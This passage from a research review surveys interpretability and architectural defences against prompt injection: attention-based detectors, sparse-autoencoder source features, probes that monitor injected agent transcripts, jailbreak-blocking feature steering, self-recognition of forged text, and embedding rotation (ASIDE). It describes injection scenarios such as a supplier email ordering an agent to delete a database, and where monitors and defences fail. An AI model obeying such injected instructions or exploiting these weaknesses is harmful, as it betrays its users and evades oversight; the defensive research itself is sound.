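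The selected heads also work poorly on agent tasks. When Kawasaki and Lee repeated the method on the same five models, the average AUROC was 0.97 on short prompts but 0.57 on AgentDojo. Selecting the heads on AgentDojo raised the second figure only to 0.62. A classifier that weighted every head reached 0.94 after training on AgentDojo, so attention can still be used to detect these attacks, but the pattern is different from the one the method looks for. On Qwen2 1.5B, 41.7% of heads paid more attention to the user's instruction during an attack, and the original rule discards all of them. The classifier's weights for AgentDojo had a cosine similarity of only 0.06–0.17 with those for other data. Kawasaki and Lee don't interpret individual heads because they had only about 50 AgentDojo samples.

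Some of the drop may come from injections that the models ignored. In Gupta and Tembey's tests, attention drift was much better at detecting successful attacks than failed ones. *BASIS* (2026) uses attention probes to predict whether a model will follow an injection, so that the software doesn't have to refuse inputs whose injections would fail.

In *Attention Is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, Zhong, Miao and colleagues use attention to locate the injected tokens and remove them from the text. This would keep the email agent from following the order to delete the database, but the employee's summary could no longer mention that the supplier's email had contained that order.

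## Sparse autoencoder features for source

Researchers build a steering vector from a contrast they choose in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its features without one. Researchers can then search those features for one that marks a token's source. If such a feature existed, the email agent's developers could read it on every token of the supplier's email, and perhaps change it to stop the agent from obeying the email.

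### What would count as a source feature

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sets strict conditions for calling something a reasoning feature. The feature must be active on text that involves reasoning, stay active when that text is paraphrased, and be inactive on text that only contains typical reasoning phrases. A source feature should meet similar conditions. It should be active on all text from a source, whatever the style, and inactive on text from elsewhere that imitates it. Changing the feature should also alter whether the model obeys text from that source.

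For a feature that marks tool output, the conditions on activity would give this pattern:

| Text in the email agent's input | Feature for tool output |
|---|---|
| The supplier's email in formal prose | Active |
| The supplier's email written like a chat request | Active |
| The employee's ordinary request | Inactive |
| An employee's message laid out like a tool result | Inactive |

The email written like a chat request is a hard case because role probes mostly classified such text by its style rather than its tag. To test the feature's effect on obedience, researchers could raise it on the employee's request, which should make the agent less likely to carry out the request. Lowering it on the email should make the agent more likely to follow the email. Changing random features by the same amount should have much less effect.

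A feature can only reflect information the model has. When an employee pastes a supplier's email into the chat, no tag identifies the supplier, so it is more realistic to look for a feature that represents the role tag or channel.

### Why a standard autoencoder may miss it

A standard sparse autoencoder encodes each token's activation separately, while source is a property of a whole span of text. A source feature is still possible, because attention can copy information from the tag into the activation of every later token. In the autoencoders trained in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026), about 20 features are active per token. A source feature would have to be one of them on every token of a long email, so training would favour it only if it reduced the reconstruction error more than another feature for the token's content would. The paper's standard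 autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B captured 73% of the variance in the activations, and a weak source signal could lie in the other 27%.

The model may also store a message's source at the tag tokens and look it up through attention when needed. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) used crosscoders, a variant of sparse autoencoders that learns one dictionary for two models, and found features specific to the chat model. Some were particularly active at the boundaries of the chat template. Such a feature can mark where a message starts, but it is not active on the message's text.

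Training data also affect whether an autoencoder learns role features. Luo and colleagues used general text without role tags, which provides little training signal for learning roles. In *Turn-Averaged Sparse Autoencoders for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), autoencoders trained only on assistant turns reconstructed user turns 1.5 to 3 times worse than assistant turns. At layer 21, the normalised error was 0.088 on assistant turns and 0.272 on user turns, and training on both roles cut the user-turn error to 0.101. The assistant-only dictionary therefore lacks something present in user turns, which could be their role, wording or subject matter.

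### Features that persist across tokens

Luo and colleagues changed the autoencoder so that a feature can carry information forward. If aⱼ(t) is the usual activation of feature j at token t, the feature also has a running state sⱼ(t):

sⱼ(t) = λⱼ sⱼ(t−1) + (1 − λⱼ) aⱼ(t)

The decoder reconstructs the model's activation from these states. Training sets a separate λⱼ for each feature, capped at 0.999, and raises it if carrying the state forward helps reconstruct the activations at later tokens.

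Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on each token of a ten-token injected sentence and zero everywhere else. Its state depends on λ as follows:

| Position | State with λ = 0.1 | State with λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| First token of the sentence | 9.0 | 1.0 |
| Last token of the sentence | 10.0 | 6.5 |
| One token later | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Ten tokens later | 0.0 | 2.3 |
| Fifty tokens later | 0.0 | 0.03 |

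Luo and colleagues call the 1% of features with the highest λ slow and the 50% with the lowest λ fast. Fast features often respond to particular strings, such as "function" in code. Slow features tend to follow a topic, such as cosmology or ethnic conflict. On Gemma-2-2B, a probe using only the slowest 1% identified the subject of exam questions with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.83 for all features and 0.52 for a random 1% of a standard autoencoder's features. Reconstruction was as good as with the standard autoencoder.

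The running state captures a property of a span. In a sequence of sentences on four subjects, the slow features' states were more similar within a subject than across subjects, with a gap of 0.57. The gap was 0.03 for the same features' activations on single tokens.

Unlike topic, source changes abruptly at a tag. If a feature for user text had λ = 0.9 and a steady state of 10, it would still be at 3.5 after ten tokens of the supplier's email. Averaging over each turn separately avoids this carryover but would mix the employee's own words with any email pasted into the same message.

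### Monitoring for an earlier injection

Luo and colleagues tested whether slow features preserve signs of a prompt injection. They took AgentDojo transcripts of a Llama 3.3 70B agent using banking, travel and office tools, and fed them to a much smaller monitor model, Gemma-2-2B. The runs with injections included only failed attacks, so the monitor could not rely on harmful actions by the agent to detect an injection.

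The researchers trained a linear probe to separate injected from clean runs at the last token of the untrusted text, then applied it without retraining at points up to 350 tokens later. They compared the slow and fast features with Gemma's raw activations, two kinds of standard autoencoder, and a "temporal" autoencoder whose designers decide in advance which features should be long-lasting.

The fast features and the standard autoencoders gave the strongest signals at the end of the untrusted text. Their accuracy then fell towards chance, while the slow features kept a clearer signal at longer distances. Luo and colleagues plot these results as curves without stating the values.

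Slow decay is probably only part of the reason. In the paper's examples of Gemma features, the highest λ is 0.918. At that rate, a state halves about every eight tokens, and less than a trillionth of it remains after 350. A feature at the cap of 0.999 would keep 70% of its state after the same 350 tokens. Luo and colleagues suggest that later tokens also reactivate the same features, because Gemma's activations still carry the earlier context.

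The signal may not reflect source. Slow features follow topics, and an injected task often changes the topic. The length and position of the injections may also have contributed to the signal, as with the exposure probes. No test used the same command from two sources.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the features affect the monitor's judgement. They appended a yes-or-no question about whether to flag the transcript, then steered Gemma at the question's last token. For each kind of autoencoder, they built the steering vector v from the 128 features with the largest probe weights, adding up the features' directions in proportion to those weights. They scaled the push to 10% of the activation's length and averaged this quantity over the runs:

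effect = ½ [m(h + αv) − m(h − αv)]

Here m is the raw score for "yes" minus the raw score for "no". Luo and colleagues found that slow features had the largest and most consistently positive effect at every distance, while directions from the standard autoencoders had small or negative effects. The comparison is fair in that the pushes were equal in size, but the slow direction combined 128 of only 164 features, while the fast one combined 128 of 8,192, and the comparison included no random direction.

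The intervention changed only Gemma's answer about a finished transcript. The Llama agent had already acted, and Luo and colleagues say they did not establish any effect on its actions. The experiment is therefore evidence about how a monitor judges injections, but it does not show whether any such feature controls whether an agent obeys them.

### Features that respond to a few tokens

A feature can separate two kinds of text by responding to a few common words. Ma and colleagues studied reasoning, one of the roles that role probes measure. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into the web text.

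Between 45% and 90% of the features responded, but the lowest threshold for a response was a shift of only 0.2 standard deviations. With a threshold of 0.8, 23–66% still responded in the main tests.

For 248 of the remaining features, a language model looked for counterexamples by writing non-reasoning texts that activated the feature and paraphrasing reasoning texts until the feature barely activated. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. The model had up to ten rounds to find three counterexamples of each kind, so the procedure might also reject features that are useful but imperfect.

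Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why sparsity might favour such cues. Suppose an activation is

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is a fixed direction for a recurring cue, and g varies from text to text across n other directions, with an average squared length of one. If p is the strength of the sparsity penalty, the share of the varying part's squared length that survives in the sparse code is on average at most

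2φ(u)/u, with u = p√n / (2b)

where φ is the standard normal density. With p/b = 0.5, the limit is 48% for 16 directions and less than 0.01% for 256. The derivation assumes an ideal dictionary of perpendicular directions, and Ma and colleagues treat it as motivation rather than a model of real training.

If the model marks every tool token with the same direction, sparsity should make that direction easier to find. But if the representation of tool text varies with the wording, the autoencoder may instead keep only a cue such as an email header. Researchers can avoid word cues more easily for source than for reasoning, because they can put identical text in different role tags, as Ye and colleagues did.

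### Labels and steering

A feature with a convincing label may still steer a model poorly. *AxBench* (2025) tests whether steering can make a model work a given concept, such as baseball, into its answers. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. Sparse autoencoder features did worse than simple baselines, and prompting worked best.

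Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) reply in *Steering LLMs?* that better feature selection and labelling close much of the gap. They matched features to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, kept those likely to affect the output, and tuned the steering strength for each one. Sparse features then came close to LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but fell short of prompting.

Their matching method could help in a search for source features. It measures the share of a text's tokens on which a feature is active, so it treats the label as a property of the whole text. Role tags could replace the Stack Exchange tags without extra labeling, since the software already supplies them. But neither side of this dispute tested source features, because adding baseball to an answer is a different task from changing whose instructions a model follows.

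A feature's interpretability also may not reliably predict its usefulness. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2025 study by a different group of Wang and colleagues, which found some correlation between interpretability and usefulness for steering, mainly in very sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen's own results suggest that high sparsity may not be crucial. In *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026), the number of features specific to one tool poorly predicted whether steering worked.

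*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) shows how a feature's label can mislead. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was most active where the model gave disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Moderate steering along the feature's direction replaced the disclaimers with a contemplative voice, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. Stronger steering removed the disclaimers entirely.

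They also found three features that could substitute for one another. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three produced placeholder text in 7 of 72 outputs. Random directions that distorted the activations equally produced it in 6 of 2,400. Features for tool output might compensate for one another in the same way, as attention heads can.

### Sparse features as defences

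Adjusting sparse features can stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. To find which features to adjust, Assogba and colleagues run the model on each harmful request alone and then inside a jailbreak prompt. They compare activations only on the tokens of the request, which are identical in both runs. They then use a statistical test to select the features that shift consistently, and the defence pushes these back towards their values for the plain request.

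The sparse defence was trained on five kinds of jailbreak and tested on thirteen. On all four models, it clearly beat steering with an ordinary difference of means at the same layer. It also preserved knowledge, instruction following and fluency better in 11 of 12 comparisons. Good protection often required tens to hundreds of features.

These experiments show that surrounding text changes how a model represents a request's own tokens and that sparse features can capture the change. The request and the jailbreak text both came from the user, so the experiments don't directly test the effect of source. But the same comparison would suit the email agent well. Researchers could place the deletion order in a user message in one run and a tool message in another, then look for features that differ on the order's tokens.

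Assogba and colleagues discard any feature that shifts in more than 95% of pairs, because such a shift probably reflects a template or style. A good source feature should also shift in nearly every pair, so this step would need to change to avoid removing it.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) uses the autoencoder without choosing any features. It replaces the activation at one layer with its reconstruction and leaves out the error that feature steering usually adds back. Across six models, this cut the median success rate of one automated jailbreak attack from 55.0% to 19.05%, and of another from 19.35% to 9.7%. On one Gemma model, attacks prepared against the undefended version succeeded 0.9% of the time when about 11 features were active per token, and 21.2% when about 310 were. This suggests that these attacks depend on details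 that a sparse reconstruction loses. The reconstruction treats all text alike, so if it protected the email agent, it would not do so by recognising the supplier.

### Features for speakers and addressees

No study appears to have isolated a sparse feature for system, user or tool text. Some features affect whether a model relies on its prompt or its memory, but that is a different distinction, because the prompt contains text from every source. The closest work is on who the model is speaking as and whom it is addressing.

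Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, compared Gemma-3-4B answering as the usual assistant, playing an assigned character and writing a story. They looked for features at the tokens between turns and at the words "you" and "I". For the tokens between turns, they kept only features that stayed active when they reworded the instruction to play a character or tell a story. This guards against some of the word cues that Ma and colleagues found.

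After all the filters, 108 features remained at layer 9, 225 at layer 17 and 196 at layer 22. Amplifying them brought out the assistant for 8 features at layer 9, 5 at layer 17 and 2 at layer 22. Four of these 15, all at layer 9, made the model step out of character, for example to comment on how it would play the part. Three of the four also did so after the character had replied, but only if the steering covered part of a later user message.

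This is good evidence for features that affect which character the model adopts. But the model produced all three kinds of output, so the contrast doesn't separate text by source. Danilov and colleagues did not compare user messages with tool outputs or test which instructions the model obeyed.

Sun, Jun and colleagues (2026), in *No Matter Who You Are*, studied features for the presence of an addressee in Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They contrasted the model's own chat template with other templates, conversational instructions with requests to continue a text, and first-person wording with third-person wording. Removing the resulting directions from the weights usually made the models worse at identifying the addressee in a conversation among several people.

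Steering with these features changed sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user. In the chat models, 58 of 60 comparisons on Gemma and 54 of 60 on Llama were significant in the expected direction. In the models without chat training, 0 of 32 were on Gemma and 4 of 32 on Llama. Steering with random features at the same strength had no such effect.

On the Llama chat model, the same feature ranked first for the correct chat template and for first-person wording. A feature that responds to both would fail the test with imitations, since anyone can write in the first person. Experiments with role probes showed a similar overlap between tags and style, but here the researchers measured features on the model's replies, not on the incoming text.

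Sun and colleagues also trained Gemma models with "John" in place of "user" as the role tag, then replaced John with five other names. When a user challenged a correct answer, the larger model gave in 55% of the time with John and 54% on average with the other names. Sycophancy therefore seemed to depend on having an addressee rather than on the name in the tag. The experiment did not include two people giving conflicting orders, and the steering acted on every token, so neither test shows whether such a feature could make the agent favour the employee over the supplier.

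## Prompt against memory, and a model's own words against other people's

Researchers have also tried using these tools to distinguish information in the prompt from facts stored in the model's weights, and text the model generated from text someone else wrote. Neither distinction determines whether the email agent should obey the supplier, but both are easier to test and give some idea of what the tools can do when nobody is attacking the model.

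### A document that contradicts a known fact

Suppose a prompt includes a document that gives London as the capital of France, and the user asks for the capital. The model can take "London" from the prompt or "Paris" from memory, meaning the facts it learned in training. The model should rely on the prompt if the document is newer than the training data, but not if the document contains a mistake.

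In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for the part of a model that controls whether it answers from a document or from memory. They gave the model each document and question twice, once with an instruction to use only the document and once with an instruction to ignore it. They counted a document and question as correct only if the model answered correctly both times. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on this task, then patched its attention outputs at the last token between runs that differed only in the instruction. Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. The answers entered the last token's activation mostly in later layers, so the model seems to select the source before it retrieves the answer.

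They then trained a single direction u at layer 16 so that patching along it would switch the answer. To test it, they deleted the written instruction and set the activation's position along u by hand:

h′ = h − (u·h) u + c·u

With c = 6 the model should follow the document, and with c = −6 it should follow its memory. Steering the fine-tuned model this way gave a pair accuracy of 83%, compared with 95% for the written instruction. The same direction gave 73% on the ordinary chat version of Llama, which had no training on the task and did much worse with written instructions. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

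Because u was trained for its effect, the patch could have activated a pathway the model does not normally use, as Makelov and colleagues warned. Two results make this less likely. First, u also worked in versions of the model on which it was not trained. Second, the written instructions themselves moved activations along u, by an amount that correlated strongly (0.908) with how well each version did the task. Control through u was weaker when the document changed only one step of a calculation than when the model could copy the answer directly.

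Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, tested whether a direction for following documents over memory exists before any training on conflicts. In the released chat version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, they computed the difference of means between cases where the model followed a false document and cases where it followed its memory. Then they trained copies of the model to follow documents. Subtracting the original direction from the copy that had improved most lowered its rate of following documents by 27.6 percentage points more than subtracting a random vector of the same length. Adding it to the untrained model raised the rate by 10.9 points more than adding a random vector. Training therefore seems to have strengthened something already present. The subtraction also left more answers undecided between the two sources (41%, compared with 27%),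 so part of the drop is a loss of clear answers.

### Sparse features for the same choice

Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, controlled the choice with sparse autoencoder features. Their method, SpARE, sorts conflict cases by which source the model followed. It selects the features whose activity gives the most information about the outcome, and averages each one over the document cases (z_C) and the memory cases (z_M). To push the model towards memory, it removes the document features and adds the memory features:

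h′ = h + α (W_dec z⁺ − W_dec z⁻), with z⁻ = min(z, z_C) and z⁺ = max(z_M − z, 0)

If a document feature averages 5 but is at 3 on the current input, the method removes only 3. If a memory feature averages 4 and is at 1, the method adds 3. Swapping z_C and z_M pushes the model towards the document instead.

The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer on one set of questions where the sources conflict. The example prompts include conflicts already resolved in favour of the intended source.

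| Method | Llama 3 8B, memory | Llama 3 8B, document | Gemma 2 9B, memory | Gemma 2 9B, document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 42.7% | 26.3% | 46.0% |
| Steering vector | 37.9% | 51.9% | 27.7% | 46.9% |
| Example prompts | 43.7% | 73.4% | 43.1% | 70.2% |
| SpARE | 47.5% | 77.7% | 44.1% | 73.8% |

SpARE did best in both directions, using less than 0.05% of Gemma's features at the edited layers. Sparse features therefore work better here than in the tests on adding a topic to an answer. But when Zhao and colleagues only removed the unwanted features, the model's accuracy fell to zero on both the document's answer and the remembered one. They take this as a sign that removal works, but it also shows that the selected features do more than choose a source.

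Every method they tested was worse at switching answers from the document to memory than from memory to the document. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) likewise reports that copying from the prompt is easier to induce than recall. The document's answer is already in the prompt, whereas the model has to retrieve the remembered answer from its weights.

### Attention heads that serve both sources

If a model kept the prompt and memory apart, some of its components might handle only the prompt and others only memory. *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) described such components, calling them "context heads" and "memory heads". Pruning heads for one source raised the model's use of the other, by 44.0% for memory and 38.5% for the prompt.

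Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same attention head can support the model's memory in one context and the prompt in another. They asked a small Gemma model about capitals, with no false information in the prompt, one false sentence, or a persuasive false paragraph, and switched off heads one at a time. Of the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the prompt's false answer with a single sentence, two lowered it when removed with a paragraph. Removing one of these two changed the probability by +0.13 with the sentence and −0.17 with the paragraph.

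The effects of removing several heads at once weren't additive either. With persuasive paragraphs, the probability of the remembered answer started at 0.03. It rose to 0.12 with the most useful head removed and to 0.24 with the top three removed, but fell back to 0.14 with the top ten removed. Removing an early head changes the input to later heads, which can change what they do.

They also showed mathematically how such a head can arise. In a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, the second head can learn both to copy a word from the prompt and to recall a fact. When a prompt calls for both, the model gives the remembered answer if

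e^C₁ · C₃ < e^C₂ · C₄

C₁ and C₂ set how strongly the head attends to the word in the prompt and to the subject of the fact. C₃ and C₄ set how strongly it then writes each answer. The same weights produce both answers, so deleting the head removes both. In a simplified version of this setup, ordinary training produces such a head.

This is evidence against a clean separation by component, but it doesn't rule out controlling which source the model uses. Li and colleagues run the model twice, saving the outputs of a few reliable heads in the first run and adding scaled copies of them in the second. With persuasive paragraphs in the prompt, this raised Gemma's average accuracy on the true facts from 0.2% to 73.4%, compared with 52.7% for editing in a single run and 42.4% for pruning heads.

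Gupta and Gupta found more specialised heads. Removing the heads that mattered most in their conflict task reversed the model's preference in 84.3% of conflict cases, but in only 0.8% of cases in a matched recall task. The two findings are compatible because the head tests used one format of conflict, and the heads in Gemma changed roles between formats. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also cites the role changes as a reason editing a single head may not steer a model reliably.

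### How credible the document sounds

A model may weigh a claim by how certain it sounds. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) presented the same false claim as fact in one prompt, where the grass was "definitely purple", and as an unverified rumour in another. They call this difference authority, but credibility is the better word here because the difference concerns whether to believe a claim, not whether to obey an instruction.

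They computed a credibility direction from prompts in which the document and the model's memory agreed, so the direction could not simply encode which source had won. Adding it to rumour prompts on Qwen2.5-7B raised the rate of following the document from 14% to 76%. They also swapped natural positions along the direction between matched prompts, at eight layers in turn, and measured

gap closure = (rise in rumour prompts + fall in "definitely" prompts) / original difference

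The result was 68% on Qwen, 56% on Llama and 30% on OLMo, while random directions gave about zero. The formula adds two effects, so swaps that carried over all of the wording's influence would score 200%. At 68%, each swap carried over about a third of it on average. This is good evidence that the unedited model uses the direction, but something else must carry most of the wording's influence.

The direction transferred poorly between tasks. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction from the colour questions closed 8.5% of the gap, compared with 57.4% for one from the same task. On questions about states and countries, a direction from one set detected credibility in the other almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995, but swapping along it shifted the answers by at most 0.038. The wording shifted them by 0.45 to 0.49. This last test edited only one layer at a time,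 and editing several at once might have had a larger effect.

### Recognising its own writing

Distinguishing a model's own words from other people's matters for the email agent because software can insert "assistant" messages that the model never wrote. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) began by testing whether a model can recognise its own writing. Shown one text at a time, the chat-trained Llama 3 8B told its own texts from human ones with 57–66% accuracy on three of four datasets, and performed at chance on the fourth. The version without chat training performed at chance on all four.

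The model had done better in an earlier test, partly because the texts differed in length. When it saw two texts trimmed to the same length, it could barely tell its own from those of other chat models, though it could still tell its own from human writing at a rate better than chance. It may therefore be recognising the style of chatbots in general.

Researchers built a vector from 290 pairs of texts that the model had judged correctly, subtracting the average activation for human texts from the average for the model's own. Steering with this vector at layers 14 to 16 could make the model claim or deny authorship of almost any text, whoever had written it. Steering towards claiming authorship at layer 16 did not affect answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions, so the vector doesn't just produce agreement. Removing the vector at that layer cut claims of authorship from about 50% to under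 30%.

In a further test, they added the vector to the tokens of a text as the model read it, but not to the token before the answer. This changed which of two texts the model claimed as its own. This test is the closest parallel to making the supplier's email look like the employee's words. However, removing the vector from those tokens made the model less sure of the right answer in only 53–58% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. This direction can evidently influence the model while it reads, but the model normally depends little on it until it forms an answer.

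The texts that scored highest along the vector were cheerful and conversational, and the lowest were unpleasant or technical. The vector seems to track style, much as role probes give high reasoning scores to text that imitates a model's reasoning. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) found a strong linear signal in activations that separates a model's own summaries from human ones, even when the summaries are very short, but this signal may also reflect style. *Know Thyself?* (2025) used a stricter design, in which ten models judged one another's texts as well as their own, and reached a sceptical conclusion about self-recognition.

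### Injected concepts and inserted words

A model could also, in principle, recognise its own words from traces of the computation that produced them. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for such traces in Claude models. He computed a vector for each of 50 words, such as "bread", and added it to the activations while asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The same vectors did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions.

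He then injected a word over the tokens of an unrelated sentence and asked the model either to name the word it was thinking about or to repeat the sentence exactly. All the models did better than chance at getting both right, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. A model can therefore distinguish the text from the injection at the same token positions, at least when it is told which one to report.

In a third experiment, Lindsey gave the model a sentence and told it to respond with the first word that came to mind, but forced the answer to be an unrelated word. When asked afterwards whether it had intended that word, the model usually answered that it was an accident. It more often answered that the word was intended if Lindsey had injected the word's concept over the earlier sentence. Injecting a different concept, or injecting the right one after the forced answer, had much less effect.

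This is causal evidence that whether the model claims words as its own depends on earlier activations, but it does not establish that the model remembers an intention. The injection may have made the sentence seem to be about bread, so that "bread" later seemed like a natural reply. In that case, ordinary text about bread might have the same effect, and an attacker could write that text.

Later studies have replicated the first experiment in part and disputed what it means:

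- *Latent Introspection* (2026) removed the injection before asking about it, so only stored activations could reveal it. The model detected 39.9% of injections, with 0.8% false alarms, when the prompt explained how this could work. Without the explanation, the injection had a negligible effect.
- *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that in small models the binary test is confounded by a general push towards "yes", which also affects questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The confound may not arise in larger models.
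- *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found little such bias on factual questions, but many more "yes" answers to absurd questions that resembled the test.
- *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections. It asks whether they represent their own states or merely react to an irregularity and then report it.

The last objection matters less for separating sources than for introspection. Reacting to irregularity could still help a model reject forged messages, but the model would miss any forgery that looks normal.

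*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can detect forged text presented as their own, without intervening on activations. The study used harmless questions on which a model had a stable preference, such as whether it prefers indie games or blockbusters, and inserted text arguing for the other side into the model's reasoning, its answer or an earlier turn. When asked directly, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9–35% of the insertions and never labeled its own text as inserted, so its average accuracy across the two kinds of text was 55–68%, compared with 50% for guessing. With the strongest prompting, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning.

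Noticing an insertion was only weakly correlated with resisting it (0.08 across all models and conditions). When the insertion was in the answer itself, Opus 4.5 identified it but still went along with it in 28% of cases. Mismatched style mainly affected whether a model noticed the insertion, and a mismatched preference mainly affected whether it went back to its usual answer.

The cues could also be accidental. In replayed agent transcripts, Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags that the test software had added, and removing the tags changed its answers substantially. Claude Opus 4.6 classified nearly all the coding transcripts as not its own, including most of its own successful ones. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) prompts Llama 3.1 70B to look for abrupt changes of style, so the model could answer correctly there without relying on any memory of having written the text.

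### Why obedience is a different problem

In the capital-city task, the researcher knows both possible answers in advance, and each source supplies exactly one. This makes it easy to collect clean examples of each outcome and fit a direction that moves the model from one to the other. Outcomes are more varied for an agent, which could obey the supplier through many different actions or resist by writing a summary, giving a warning or refusing.

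The model also chooses between the prompt and its memory only once, just before a short answer, so editing the last token can be enough. Agents, however, go back to the injected text at every step. Yu and colleagues found that editing one token protected short runs but failed in longer ones when the edit was at a later layer.

A persuasive paragraph changed what attention heads did, and the word "definitely" changed which source a model followed, even though nobody in these experiments was trying to defeat the control. An attacker can use both deliberately. A document can contradict what is in the weights but can't add text to them, so memory has one protection that the employee's messages lack.

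In other ways, the choice between prompt and memory is harder to control. Steering can only bring out a fact the model already knows, and neither source is always right. A single setting also applies to the whole prompt. If the email agent relied only on memory, it would ignore the supplier's instruction, but it would also ignore the employee's request and the delivery date. It needs to use the date in the email without following the email's instruction about the database. Minder and colleagues leave open whether their direction affects instruction-following, which researchers could test by steering the model along it while the model reads an email that contains an instruction.

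## Building the distinction into the architecture

The software that runs the email agent can identify which tokens came from the supplier's email. An ordinary model gets this information only from the role tag around the message, and attention has to carry it to all the other tokens. Since 2024, several groups have changed models so that the software can label each token directly, through a channel that the text cannot affect. In a simple example, Wang and colleagues put a position gap between system and user messages.

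### Adding a vector for each source

A transformer starts by looking up each token in a table of vectors, called embeddings. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a second table with one learned vector for each of four classes: system, user, data and model output. The first layer then receives

input = embedding of the token + embedding of its class

The second table adds only 16,384 numbers to the model, 4,096 per vector, and the model learns them during fine-tuning. On Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, four simple attacks succeeded 49.4% of the time on average when special tokens marked the data, and 33.7% when the model also had class vectors. About half of the improvement came from one attack, which puts a fake answer in the data, followed by a new instruction. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers limited protection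 against attackers who adapt to it. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) extends the method with a second learned vector for each class.

### Rotating the embeddings of data

*ASIDE* uses two classes, instructions and data, and learns no new vectors. Instruction tokens keep their normal embeddings. For data tokens, the model takes the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

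(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …) → (−x₂, x₁, −x₄, x₃, …)

Suppose the embedding of "delete" is (3, 1, −2, 4). The word enters the first layer unchanged when it appears in the employee's request, but rotated to (−1, 3, −4, −2) when it appears in the supplier's email. The two vectors have the same length, and they are at a right angle because their dot product is −3 + 3 + 8 − 8 = 0. The same rotation applies to every data token, so "delete" is as similar to "remove" within the email as it is within the request.

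The supplier can choose the words of the email but not the label, and the software rotates every token labelled as data. To get (3, 1, −2, 4) into the model, the supplier would need a token whose embedding is (1, −3, 4, 2) before rotation. The vocabulary is fixed, and there is no reason for it to contain such a token, especially when the match has to hold in thousands of dimensions. This protects only the input to the first layer, and the wording of the email still affects the activations in later layers.

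Pretraining doesn't include rotated embeddings, so the model needs fine-tuning to use them. The *ASIDE* experiments used about 52,000 ordinary examples of tasks, inputs and answers, none of which contained attacks. The comparison models were trained on the same data, with special tokens around each block and a prompt explaining which block was which.

### Separation scores and their cost

The table gives results on the separation score and utility measure of Zverev and colleagues for four of the six base models.

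| Model | Separation, comparison model | Separation, class vectors | Separation, rotation | Utility, comparison model | Utility, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.7% | 68.5% | 81.0% | 38.8% | 39.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3% | 62.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.8% | 41.9% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.3% | 34.7% | 71.4% | 58.9% | 66.3% |

The rotation raised separation on all six models. Utility did not fall on four of them, but it dropped from 70.3% to 63.0% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.0% to 25.3% on Mistral 7B. Mistral also had the largest gain in separation, 44.1 percentage points, but because its utility was so low, its separation score is based on only about a quarter of the examples.

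The researchers also tested rotation angles from 22.5 to 180 degrees on Qwen3 8B, and separation peaked at 90. Distance alone cannot explain this, since a 180-degree rotation moves each embedding further from its original position.

The rotation also helped against injections. Averaged over the six models, attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% for instructions hidden in text documents, from 15.3% to 8.8% for those hidden in code, and from 45.6% to 28.1% for the four attacks that Wu and colleagues had used. The effect on those four attacks varied widely by model. Success fell from 33.4% to 9.6% on Mistral but only from 43.3% to 41.3% on Llama 3.1 8B. In two of four tests with direct attacks by users, success fell by about nine percentage points, and in the other two it hardly changed.

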